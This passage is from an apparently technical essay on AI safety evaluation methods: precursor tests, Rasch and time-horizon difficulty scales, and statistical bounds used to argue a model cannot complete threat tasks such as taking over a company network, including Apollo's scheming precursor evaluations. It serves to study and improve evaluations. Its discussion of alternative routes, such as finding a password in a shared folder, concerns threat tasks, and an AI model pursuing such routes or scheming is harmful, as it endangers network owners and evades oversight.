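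Still, a miss in Apollo's analysis isn't always a counterexample to the prerequisite ordering. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its precursor runs has the ability, even though it falls below a threshold of 0.3. If it is also inclined to scheme, it could easily score above 0.1 on the target. It is hard to doubt that scheming requires some ability to reason about oneself, and the back-test is stronger evidence against using precursor scores as an alarm than against that claim.

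This is only one case, and Apollo presents it as a research note on a small set of evaluations and warns against drawing broad conclusions. But the tests came from a specialist organisation that had used them to assess a leading model, and a threshold based on them would have been unsafe. Apollo recommends measuring the target capability directly where possible. For threat tasks that no model has passed, direct measurement shows only that models still fail, so it doesn't provide the early warning that the precursor is meant to give.

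### When the dependence is built in

Apollo could not know whether scheming required the abilities in its precursor suites. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, removed much of that uncertainty by building complex tasks out of simpler ones. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as changing "run" to "running" or making a letter upper case, and 38 were composites that chained simple operations, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING".

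The researchers tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about twenty checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task, 80% in the main comparison. They wanted to know whether models learned the simple tasks first and whether the order was the same across models.

The order was similar across models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, and the lowest was 0.64. This is encouraging for hold-out tests because it suggests that an order found in some models will often appear in others, even when another organisation trained them on different data. But the order of any two particular tasks could still differ between models. With a rank correlation of 0.81, roughly a fifth of task pairs would typically appear in opposite orders in two models (assuming a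 normal distribution and no ties).

In 22 of 76 cases (29%), a composite task emerged before at least one of its components, even though the researchers had built every composite out of its components. The composite emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. In the other 54 cases, it emerged no earlier than its components.

An inversion, where a model scores higher on a whole task than on one of its steps, suggests that something is wrong with the measurement or that the model did not have to do that step. If a model has to complete two steps, it can't reach 80% on the whole task unless it is at least 80% accurate at each step.

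Measurement error could explain some of the inversions. The upper-case test has only 26 items, so a model needs 21 right to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would fail about 18% of the time, and the researchers would then record the skill as emerging at a later checkpoint than it did. Most of the composites have well over a hundred items, so luck affects them much less.

The component tests also differ from the steps they stand for. The upper-case test involves a single letter, while the composite involves a whole word. The model is given a sentence in the first-letter test but starts from one word in the composites. All three cases in which a composite came before both components involved the first-letter task.

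A model may be able to pass some composites by an alternative route. One composite asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. In Liu and colleagues' example, "hello" becomes "hola", so a model could answer "h" by copying the first letter of the English word, without knowing any Spanish. This shortcut works for many words that the two languages share. A model trained to predict text might well find it, even though nobody designing the task would have listed it.

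The method also makes the order look more consistent than it is, because it counts a composite as in order if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its component. When checkpoints are widely spaced, this can hide cases where the composite emerged first. Liu and colleagues give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens of training text, although twenty checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be closer to 50 billion apart.

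A composite that never emerges can't emerge before its components, so it always counts as being in order. Liu and colleagues mention that composites involving spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout training, and 14 of the 38 composites are of this kind. If none of these ever emerged and they made up the same share of the 76 cases, 28 cases were bound to be in order. The failure rate among the other 48 would be 46% (22 cases). This is a rough guess, but including tasks that no model has passed always makes the order look more reliable, as it does when a developer tests the order on a threat task that no model has completed.

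The choice of threshold also had a large effect. When Liu and colleagues defined emergence as reaching a given fraction of the model's own best score, the average correlation between models fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early on without being able to do the task usefully, which is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. Because the result depends on the threshold, two evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether an order exists. The third step of the hold-out test therefore requires them to write the threshold down.

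Fully trained models also sometimes fail an easy task after passing a harder one that seems to require it. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote pairs of questions in which the hard one requires all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one asks how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. When GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of the time, answered the hard question correctly, it had a 92.2% chance of also answering the easy one correctly. The figure was 96.8% in mathematics and 88.1% in programming.

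GPT-4 Turbo could obviously multiply two by three. Yang and colleagues attribute its inconsistencies to causes such as misreading a question or being distracted by irrelevant details, and their scores are for single attempts. In a hold-out test, perhaps 3% to 12% of successes will therefore look like misses even when the ordering is true by construction, though newer models may be more consistent. Telling these false failures from missing abilities is a separate problem, but evaluators should at least repeat the precursor test before they count a miss.

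In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) took the order from teachers rather than from how the questions were constructed. They used New York State's curriculum standards to identify which of about 4,100 school mathematics questions were prerequisites for which others, with an average of 16 prerequisites per question. They then checked how often a model that answered a question correctly had also answered all its prerequisites correctly. The best of eight models had done so for 48% of its correct answers, compared with 73% for a large group of students.

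The 48% figure looks worse than it is, because a model that gets each prerequisite right 94% of the time, independently, will get all 16 right only 37% of the time. The comparison with students could also be uneven if the students attempted fewer of the prerequisites. Cui and colleagues report that a language model assigned the curriculum topics and that people who checked 400 of its answers found 79% correct. But the gap between the best model and the students was about the same on the questions that people had verified.

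In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84.0% of all questions correctly, and 84.9% of the prerequisites of questions it had solved. Knowing that the model had solved an advanced question therefore barely helped predict whether it could solve the supposed prerequisites. Students answered 79.6% of all questions correctly, but 93.6% of the prerequisites of questions they had solved. An evaluator who had observed only students would have had good evidence for an order that barely appears in the model's results.

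Evaluators could easily have made a list of precursors from the school mathematics curriculum, but it would have predicted little about which questions this model could answer. School mathematics is very different from a cyberattack, though, and the model's mistakes on easy questions may again have been slips.

### Whether a result carries upward

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the order might not hold for the threat task. It might hold on every practice network but fail on a real company's network, for instance because the company has thousands of machines and therefore many more places where someone might have left a password. Tests on intermediate tasks can't rule this out, however many are run.

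The first model to pass the threat task may also be a new kind of model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, UK AISI and several universities and institutes, shows how much this can matter with a hold-out test. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. For each period, they counted a question as easy if the three strongest earlier models had all answered it correctly. They then tried to predict how well new models would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only those models' correct answers to the easy ones, including their reasoning and tool use.

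The best method had a language model compare the answers of two models at a time. Over the two most recent periods, its squared error was about a fifth of the error from guessing the average of the earlier models. But when the researchers used models from late 2024 to predict those of early 2025, the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It did no better than the simple guess in four of ten earlier and later test periods in mathematics and science.

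Errors of this kind do the most damage to inability arguments. In late 2024, a developer could have validated a method on every available model and still been too optimistic about the next generation.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint about very small models, gives more mixed evidence. Howe studied when a model learns to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in a text. Shortly before a model can do this, it forms a component that attends to the previous token. Howe measured the delay between the two events in 30 training runs, fixed a forecasting rule, and then applied it to 20 runs in two new settings. The forecasts were right in 19 of the 20. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how quickly a model changes during training, the delay more than doubled and the rule no longer fitted.

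The component still formed before the ability, so the order held after a change that made the threshold fail. Howe had an unusual advantage, because earlier researchers had already worked out how the component makes the ability possible. Nobody has that kind of understanding of how a model would take over a company network. Such an understanding is probably a better reason to expect an order to carry over than any number of successful tests.

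The best reply to the critic is that evaluators can measure how often an order found at one level of difficulty also holds at the next. Suppose models have passed practice networks at five levels of difficulty. For each precursor whose order held at one level, evaluators check whether it also held for the first models to pass the next level. Each check repeats the inference that a developer wants to make about the threat task, but here evaluators can see whether the inference was correct.

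Suppose the order fails in three of 20 such checks. The measured failure rate is then 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. Even if none of the 20 had failed, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% limit). The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the checks would involve the same models and so would not be fully independent.

These numbers would be a great improvement on current practice, although they would not show that a precursor is necessary. A developer could report, for example, that precursor claims chosen by this method have failed about 15% of the time when the task got harder, and a regulator could decide whether that was good enough. If the failure rate rose from one difficulty level to the next, the regulator would have reason to expect a higher rate at the threat task. If it jumped whenever developers changed their training methods,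 the developer would know to stop relying on the claim after such a change.

The measured rate could be too high or too low for the threat task. The tasks that models pass first may be those with the most alternative routes, so orders would fail more often on them than on a harder task with fewer routes. But small, tidy tasks are the easiest for evaluators to build, and a real network may offer routes that those tasks lack, so orders might fail more often there. Tests on larger and more realistic simulations would help show which effect is stronger, and one such test is already possible because models have completed two cyber ranges for the first time.

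## Extrapolating along a difficulty scale

Evaluators have to name a precursor before they can test an order on practice networks. A developer can avoid naming one by using a *difficulty scale*, which ranks tasks and models together. If the threat task is far above a model on the scale, the developer concludes that the model would almost certainly fail it.

People often predict failure at a hard task from failure at an easier one. For example, we can predict that someone who loses to most members of a local chess club will not beat the world champion, without arranging the match or working out which part of the game this person plays badly. The gap between two players' chess ratings even gives a rough probability of an upset, including when the players have never met.

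### One number for each model and each task

The *Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, gives each AI model a single number for its ability and each task a single number for its difficulty. The chance p that the model passes the task depends only on the gap between the two:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The scale's units are *logits*. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time. Each further logit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7, so a model passes 27% of the time when it is one logit below the task, 4.7% when it is three below and 0.09% when it is seven below. To fit the scale, evaluators collect passes and failures and find the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable (the *maximum-likelihood* values).

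Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, fitted a Rasch model to results on defensive cybersecurity tasks. Each of the 250 tasks gives an AI agent a real software project into which the researchers have inserted vulnerabilities. The agent has to find and repair them without being told what they are or where. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success was 77% for the four strongest agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The difficulty of 66 tasks was above the strongest agent's ability, so its fitted chance of success on each was below 50%. When the researchers refitted the model to resampled data, the number of such tasks ranged from 48 to 78.

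Representing ability as a single number greatly simplifies it, but sometimes works well. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 53 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 820 problems, and fitted a similar scale in which the steepness of the curve also varies between problems. When they recalculated a model's ability from one category of problems, such as spatial reasoning, the estimate usually changed by only a few tenths of a logit. They think this is partly because each problem draws on several kinds of reasoning at once. A threat task that depends heavily on one unusual skill might fit the scale less well.

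### A task that no model has passed

None of the eleven agents solved 20 of the tasks in *CWE-bench*, and a Rasch model cannot determine how difficult those tasks are.

Suppose that 20 models, all with an ability of 0, each attempt a threat task once and fail. If the difficulty of the task is 5, the chance that all of them fail is 87%. If it is 10, the chance is 99.9%. The chance keeps rising with difficulty, so no finite difficulty maximizes the likelihood. The results barely distinguish a difficulty of 5 from one of 10, but a later model with an ability of 5 would pass the task half the time if the difficulty is 5 and less than 1% of the time if it is 10.

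The failures do set a lower limit on the task's difficulty of 1.8 logits, at 95% confidence. But this only restates that the success rate of these 20 models is probably below 13.9%, which the developer could have calculated without a scale.

Fitting software often produces a finite difficulty anyway, because it penalizes extreme values. The penalty then determines how far out the task lies. Readers could easily mistake that position for a measurement when they see it on a chart. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues help prevent this by using hollow circles for tasks that every agent always solved or no agent ever solved.

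Even when some models have passed a task, its estimated difficulty depends on which other tasks and models evaluators tested. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding tasks or systems can change existing estimates. The researchers consider this a problem for AI because the population of systems keeps changing.

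Developers therefore can't use scores to place a threat task on the difficulty scale if no model has passed it. They could instead base its position on information from people who have done the task or on the task's structure.

### Difficulty from human time

The most common outside measure is how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, used it to define the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR fits a logistic curve for each model that predicts its success from the human time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster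 than people on tasks they complete.

The formula is close to the Rasch model, with human time in place of a fitted difficulty. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the model's score by a fixed number of logits, called the slope. If the task takes a person L hours and the model's 50% horizon is H hours, then

p = 1/(1 + exp(slope × log₂(L/H)))

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and experts estimate that the threat task would take a skilled person 20 hours. The task is ten times as long as the horizon, which is 3.32 doublings. With a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, the model is about 2.0 logits below the task and has a 12% chance of passing. With a slope of 1.0, it is 3.32 logits below and has a 3.5% chance.

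| Human time for the task | Chance of success, slope 0.6 | Chance of success, slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 12% |
| 20 hours | 12% | 3.5% |
| 40 hours | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 160 hours | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Evaluators can estimate the slope from shorter tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes if the slope were 0.6 and 46 minutes if it were 1.0. But they then have to assume the curve is equally steep above two hours, where the threat task is. The success rates predicted by the two slopes also differ more as tasks get longer, by a factor of two at eight hours and a factor of 12 at 160 hours.

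The horizon is uncertain too. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 729 minutes, or 2.3 times as long. If the two-hour model's horizon were underestimated by the same factor, its chance of completing the 20-hour task would be 22% instead of 12%, or 11% instead of 3.5%.

### How few long tasks there are

The January update increased METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. It now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and the 20-hour threat task is above that limit.

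The cyber scale is shorter still. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) relies on six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. UK AISI has only a few human baselines for these tasks, and experts estimated most of the times in the wider suite. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a token limit that UK AISI says understates what models can do. When models succeed on nearly every attempt at the longest tasks, there are almost no failures from which to estimate where the curve begins to fall.

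Changing the tasks can also change the models' estimated horizons. With METR's larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The fitting method also matters, but less. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in a penalty meant to keep fitted values from becoming extreme had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

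Tasks are also scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, counts only 14 METR tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. The logistic curve fell too gradually to match this drop, and crossed 50% at 59 minutes. With so few tasks, the sharp drop could be an accident of which ones METR included. This limits its value to inability arguments, which it would otherwise support by suggesting that models fail quickly beyond their range.

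The horizons still have some use, since they have risen strongly and consistently. One of the method's main authors still believes in the core results, but writes in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A developer who reports a 3.5% chance would probably be overstating that precision.

### Whether human time is the right scale

If human time determined difficulty for models, a model should have roughly a 50% chance on every task close to its 50% horizon. METR runs a model six times on each task, so all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of those tasks. But GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about two hours and 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

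The 12% chance on a 20-hour task could therefore mean that the model always passes 12% of such tasks and never passes the others. The average would be correct, but the developer cares about one particular task and would not know whether it was one the model always passes or one it never passes.

Part of the problem may be how evaluators calculate the human times. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. If most experts fail a task and a few finish it in three hours, it counts as a three-hour task, even though it is probably harder than one that every expert finishes in three hours.

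Human success rates are no better a guide to what models find difficult, at least in exam questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gathered medical, English and school mathematics questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results. They asked more than 20 language models to predict how difficult students would find the questions, and the average rank correlation with the truth was only 0.28. They also fitted a Rasch model to the language models' own answers. The resulting difficulties matched the students' even less well than the predictions did, and many of the questions that students found difficult were trivial for the models. (When most models get most questions right, the fitted difficulties also become imprecise, which would lower the correlation by itself.)

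However, something about a problem that makes it hard for people seems to register in models too. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that researchers can predict human difficulty ratings quite accurately from a model's internal activity while it reads a problem. Ratings from language models were harder to predict. The human signal also became stronger as further training improved the model. But these findings don't establish how often the model will fail, which an evaluator needs a difficulty scale to predict.

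### Difficulty from the task itself

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a measure that uses neither human results nor the scores of the models under test. The test is a new version of his earlier C-test. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order. An AI model writes each item from a rule, so the answer is known even if no one could work it out from the sequence.

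The difficulty is based on how much help a small language model needs to find the continuation. Software searches for a hint that works, such as "chemical elements", and picks the one the small model would have considered most likely after seeing the sequence. The more likely the hint, the fewer bits it adds to the difficulty. The difficulty is the hint's bits plus the base-two logarithm of the number of tokens the small model uses to reach the answer. For example, a hint with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits. If the small model then needs a thousand tokens, that adds about ten more, for a total of about 20. Each extra bit doubles the effort needed to find the answer by a systematic search.

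Hernández-Orallo gave 51 items to 12 language models. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the difficulty measure predicted quite well which items the models would fail. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell from two thirds at a difficulty of 129 bits to one third at 190 bits. The same curve gives a success rate of about 0.7% for the hardest item, at 380 bits, but this is an extrapolation because there were few items in the upper range.

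This scale is useful for studying threat tasks because an item has a position on it before any model solves the item, and that position stays the same when new models arrive. The position does depend on the choice of small model. A weaker one from the same family produced difficulty scores for only 32 items instead of 51, and its scores were generally higher.

So far the method works only for sequences. To apply it to a network takeover, evaluators would need to know a route to takeover and then find the shortest hint that leads to that route. The calculated difficulty is an upper limit, since someone might find a shorter hint. Overlooking a route with a shorter hint would therefore make the attack look harder than it is. For example, a hint about an exploit might run to several pages, while "look in the shared folder" is five words long. Hernández-Orallo's software searches for competing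 rules and shorter hints, but it has far fewer possibilities to search than an attacker has on a company network.

### An order of difficulty is not necessity

Suppose that evaluators have placed every task correctly on the difficulty scale and that the Rasch model holds exactly. An AI model has an ability of 0, the precursor has a difficulty of −1 and the threat task has a difficulty of 2. The AI model then passes the precursor 73% of the time and the threat task 12% of the time. If the outcomes are independent given the AI model's ability, it will pass the threat task in about 119 of 1,000 pairs of attempts. In about 32 of those 119 pairs, or 27%, it will fail the precursor.

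These cases do not refute the prerequisite ordering, because a model that passes the precursor 73% of the time clearly has the ability. No result could refute it within the Rasch model, which gives every AI model some chance of passing every task, so that none completely lacks the precursor ability. The scale guarantees only that each model passes the easier task more often than the harder one.

Success on the harder task comes closer to implying success on the easier one as the curve gets steeper. Multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by 2 in the formula reduces the share of threat-task passes that coincide with a failed precursor from 27% to 12%, and multiplying the gap by 5 reduces the share to 0.7%. The share reaches zero only when the curve is infinitely steep, so that each model passes every task below its ability and fails every task above it. Social scientists call this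 strict order a *Guttman scale*.

Even a perfect Guttman scale would not show that harder tasks rely on easier ones. If writing limericks were an easier task on the scale, every model that took over the network could also write limericks, and writing limericks would look as necessary as writing exploits. It matters why the order holds, because if it came only from the way companies currently train their models, a company that trained a specialised hacking model could break it.

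A single scale also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, because only the total counts. If a skill is a prerequisite, strength in other skills can't make up for lacking it. Burden and colleagues describe a kind of model that can represent this. They studied 68 entrants in a competition in which AI agents had to find a reward in a simulated arena. They used the demands of 69 tasks to estimate each agent's navigation and vision separately, then multiplied the two chances of success, since an agent that can't see gains nothing from being able to navigate. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting a task's navigation demands and a 10% chance of meeting its visual demands would then have about a 9% chance of reaching the reward. Where one ability can replace another, they add instead. But the researchers choose between multiplying and adding based on what they know about the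 task, so multiplying assumes that both abilities are necessary without testing it.

### When models pass harder tasks and fail easier ones

In the Rasch example, luck produces all the reversals. A reversal that persists over many attempts is more serious because it means that the task is in the wrong place on the scale, or that no single scale fits.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested models from 2025 on well-known puzzles that had been changed to make the answers trivial. The models solved the originals very well but tended to fail the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. This happened even when they could solve problems with the same logic and a different description, so they did not lack the logic. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes got an easy question wrong even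 though it could multiply two by three.

Newer models still have blind spots. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on simple questions about everyday situations and fitted a Rasch model to the results. The fitted abilities ranked the models in nearly the same order as their raw scores, which suggests that the scale worked reasonably well. But when the researchers compared the questions that each pair of models failed, the pattern depended on how companies had trained the models as well as on general capability. They concluded that training methods affect both the kind and the size of models' blind spots. So even if one developer's models fail a precursor test for a good reason, the result may be a poor guide to another developer's models.

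The security results in *CWE-bench* are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%, so they are close together on the scale. Yet Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Luck could produce many of these differences. If two agents each have a 16% chance of solving a task per attempt, there is about a one in four chance that the first solves it at least once in four attempts and the second fails all four. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the differences between types of weakness. For example, Astra did best at repairing cryptography and supply-chain flaws, while other agents led in other classes.

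These reversals weaken the inference from a single failure. A model that fails one easy task may have an odd gap but still be far along the scale, so evaluators should estimate its position from many tasks. Using many tasks also gives scales an advantage over individual precursors, because one misleading test affects the result less.

### Forecasts of later models

A position on a difficulty scale describes one model at one time. To know how long an inability argument will last, a developer also has to forecast how quickly models will move up the scale.

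*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compared six ways of doing this for the best models of each period, using the splits by release date that could also serve for hold-out tests. The most accurate method used the release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. The least accurate method used training compute to predict a rating based on users' preferences, then used that rating to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 0.197.

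An error of eight percentage points is much too large for an inability argument, where the developer needs to distinguish a 1% chance from a 9% chance, though it is respectable for a benchmark on which models score 50%. The averages also hide variation between tasks, which matters because a threat task is a single task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* cites an earlier study in which David Owen could predict average performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones.

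Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the back-tests provide little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts. The researchers were suitably cautious in their own forecasts. They expected AI agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They also warned that the forecasts might be too conservative because they left out the new reasoning models.

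UK AISI's estimates show how quickly a trend can change. In November 2025, it estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would take about 27 months to reach 20 hours. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months per doubling, which would shorten that time to about 16 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

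More data about past models might not settle such questions. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post that refits METR's results with a Rasch-like model, found that four reasonable growth curves fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A developer could pick any of the four and honestly report that it fit all the available data.

### What a large gap can justify

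A defender of the scale can accept that it doesn't establish necessity, but argue that to make the decision, a developer only needs to know whether the model's probability of completing the threat task is low enough.

Suppose another model has a 50% horizon of ten minutes. The 20-hour task is 120 times as long, or 6.9 doublings. The model's chance of passing is 1.6% with a slope of 0.6 and 0.1% with a slope of 1.0. These numbers are rough, but even if the model's horizon were really 20 minutes, its chances would be only 2.8% and 0.3%. Clymer and colleagues' margin of safety relies on the same reasoning, and the difficulty scale lets us measure that margin.

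The scale also accounts for alternative routes, which precursor tests can't do. If a model gets into a practice network with a stolen password, evaluators count it as a success and the fitted curve rises, even if nobody anticipated that route. As long as the threat task has about as many alternative routes as other tasks of the same difficulty, the predicted probability already allows for them. This assumption is weaker and more plausible than the claim that every route requires a particular skill.

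However, the scale doesn't apply to some tasks, and these limit how low the probability can go. Suppose that 5% of 20-hour tasks contain a shortcut that the ten-minute model would find 90% of the time. Its average chance of completing a 20-hour task is then about 6.0% if the original estimate was 1.6%, or 4.6% if it was 0.1%. Choosing an even weaker model would hardly reduce these figures if it could also find the shortcut. Once the gap is large, most of the remaining risk comes from tasks the scale doesn't apply to, and a steeper curve or a more precise horizon doesn't reduce that risk.

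Evaluators can use tasks that are safe to run to measure how often models succeed this far above their estimated ability. They could place the tasks on the scale by human time, collect attempts by models about four logits below them, and count the passes. In 500 attempts by different models on different tasks, the formula predicts nine passes, a rate of 1.8%. If 30 attempts passed, the developer would have to replace 1.8% with a figure closer to 6%. The evaluators should fix the tasks' positions before they see the results, because difficulties fitted to the results would fall after each unexpected pass and hide part of the error. They should also read the transcripts of the passes to look for shortcuts that the threat task might share.

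## Bounding the risk without assuming the order

Someone who is 95% sure that a model needs the precursor to complete the dangerous task still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and how much that matters depends on what the model could do without the precursor. Developers who rely on a precursor usually state that the model lacks it and treat the risk as zero or too small to mention. Evaluators could also state how likely the model would be to succeed if the precursor turned out to be unnecessary.

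Engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor must almost never fail, and regulators have to decide whether to accept it before anyone has seen it fail. The engineers' methods also work for AI models if the model's success at the dangerous task replaces the software's failure as the rare, harmful event.

### Counting failed attempts

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a simulated threat task, each with the same chance p of success, and fails every time. The earlier limit of 19.3% for fourteen failed models came from setting the chance of such a result, (1 − p)^n, to 5%. With any permitted error rate, a, in place of 5%, the same step gives the *zero-success bound*:

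p ≤ 1 − a^(1/n)

With 100 failed attempts and a permitted error rate of 5%, the bound is 2.95%. For large n, the bound is close to ln(1/a)/n. Because ln 20 is very close to 3, evaluators can estimate the 95% bound as 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The rule gives 3% for 100 attempts. It is less accurate for small samples. For ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%.

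The calculation doesn't mention a precursor, so the bound covers alternative routes as long as they were available in the simulation.

An evaluator can also calculate a Bayesian bound, starting with a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the probability that p is greater than some value x is (1 − x)^(n+1). The upper limit is therefore 1 − a^(1/(n+1)), the same as the zero-success bound with one extra failed attempt. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after 100 failures.

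The two limits are nearly equal but mean different things. An evaluator who uses the zero-success bound will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true success rate is. The Bayesian limit has a 95% probability of being above the true success rate, but only for someone who started with the uniform prior.

Both calculations assume that the attempts resemble the ones that matter. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates random variation between repeated attempts at one task from differences between tasks. More attempts at the same task reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. For example, a model might always take over 5% of company networks and never the rest. If evaluators choose one network at random and run 300 attempts on it, they have a 95% chance of seeing no success and reporting an upper bound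 of 1%. If they instead make one attempt on each of 300 randomly chosen networks, they will almost certainly see a success.

### Why small probabilities need so many attempts

It takes 299 failed attempts to bring the 95% bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers safety requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allowed less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. It shows that an observer with no useful prior belief, who has watched a program run without failure for some period, should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another period of the same length. To be even 50% confident that the program will survive a billion hours, the observer would first have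 to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, which is more than 110,000 years.

The same holds for attempts by an AI model. After n failures, a uniform prior on the success rate gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m attempts all fail. If evaluators have seen 1,000 failures and users then make 1,000 attempts, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the users' attempts succeeds. Evaluators would need to see about 99,000 failures to reduce that chance to 1%. Users of a popular model can easily make more attempts than its evaluators did.

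An observer can reach a stronger conclusion from a short test only by starting with strong beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test. Similarly, a developer who reports a risk of one in a million after 100 attempts gets nearly all of that confidence from other sources, often the precursor argument.

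In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier paper. They explained that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made far more testing feasible, and the main doubts had moved to other matters, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment. AI evaluators may soon be in the same position. They can automate thousands of simulated attacks, but 3,000 failed attacks on practice networks without shared folders would provide little evidence about companies that have them.

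### Assuming the worst prior

A uniform prior can make the final result too optimistic, even though giving an untested model a 50% chance of success looks cautious.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits the effect of the prior. The assessor states only well-supported beliefs, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors fit such a partial statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after the test results are in. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this as the worst-case prior, because any prior with a more pessimistic answer would contradict something the assessor has stated.

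Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much difference this makes. An assessor with a uniform prior must see software handle 4,602 requests without failure to be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. They then divided the possible failure rates into three intervals and kept only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each. The required number of requests rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they put the boundary between the upper two intervals. This increase came only from dropping the uniform prior's assumption about how probability is spread within each interval.

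An assessor using this method has to repeat the calculation for each claim, because the worst-case prior for one claim is not the worst for another. The result also depends on the beliefs that the assessor did state. The basic version assumes that attempts are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. Attempts by one model are probably not independent, since a model that overlooks a password once is likely to overlook it again.

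### Giving necessity a probability

The precursor argument can be one of the stated beliefs. Let w be the probability that the precursor is necessary. Let q, as before, be the chance that a model without the precursor completes the threat task if the precursor is not necessary. For a model that certainly lacks the precursor, the risk is then:

risk = (1 − w) × q

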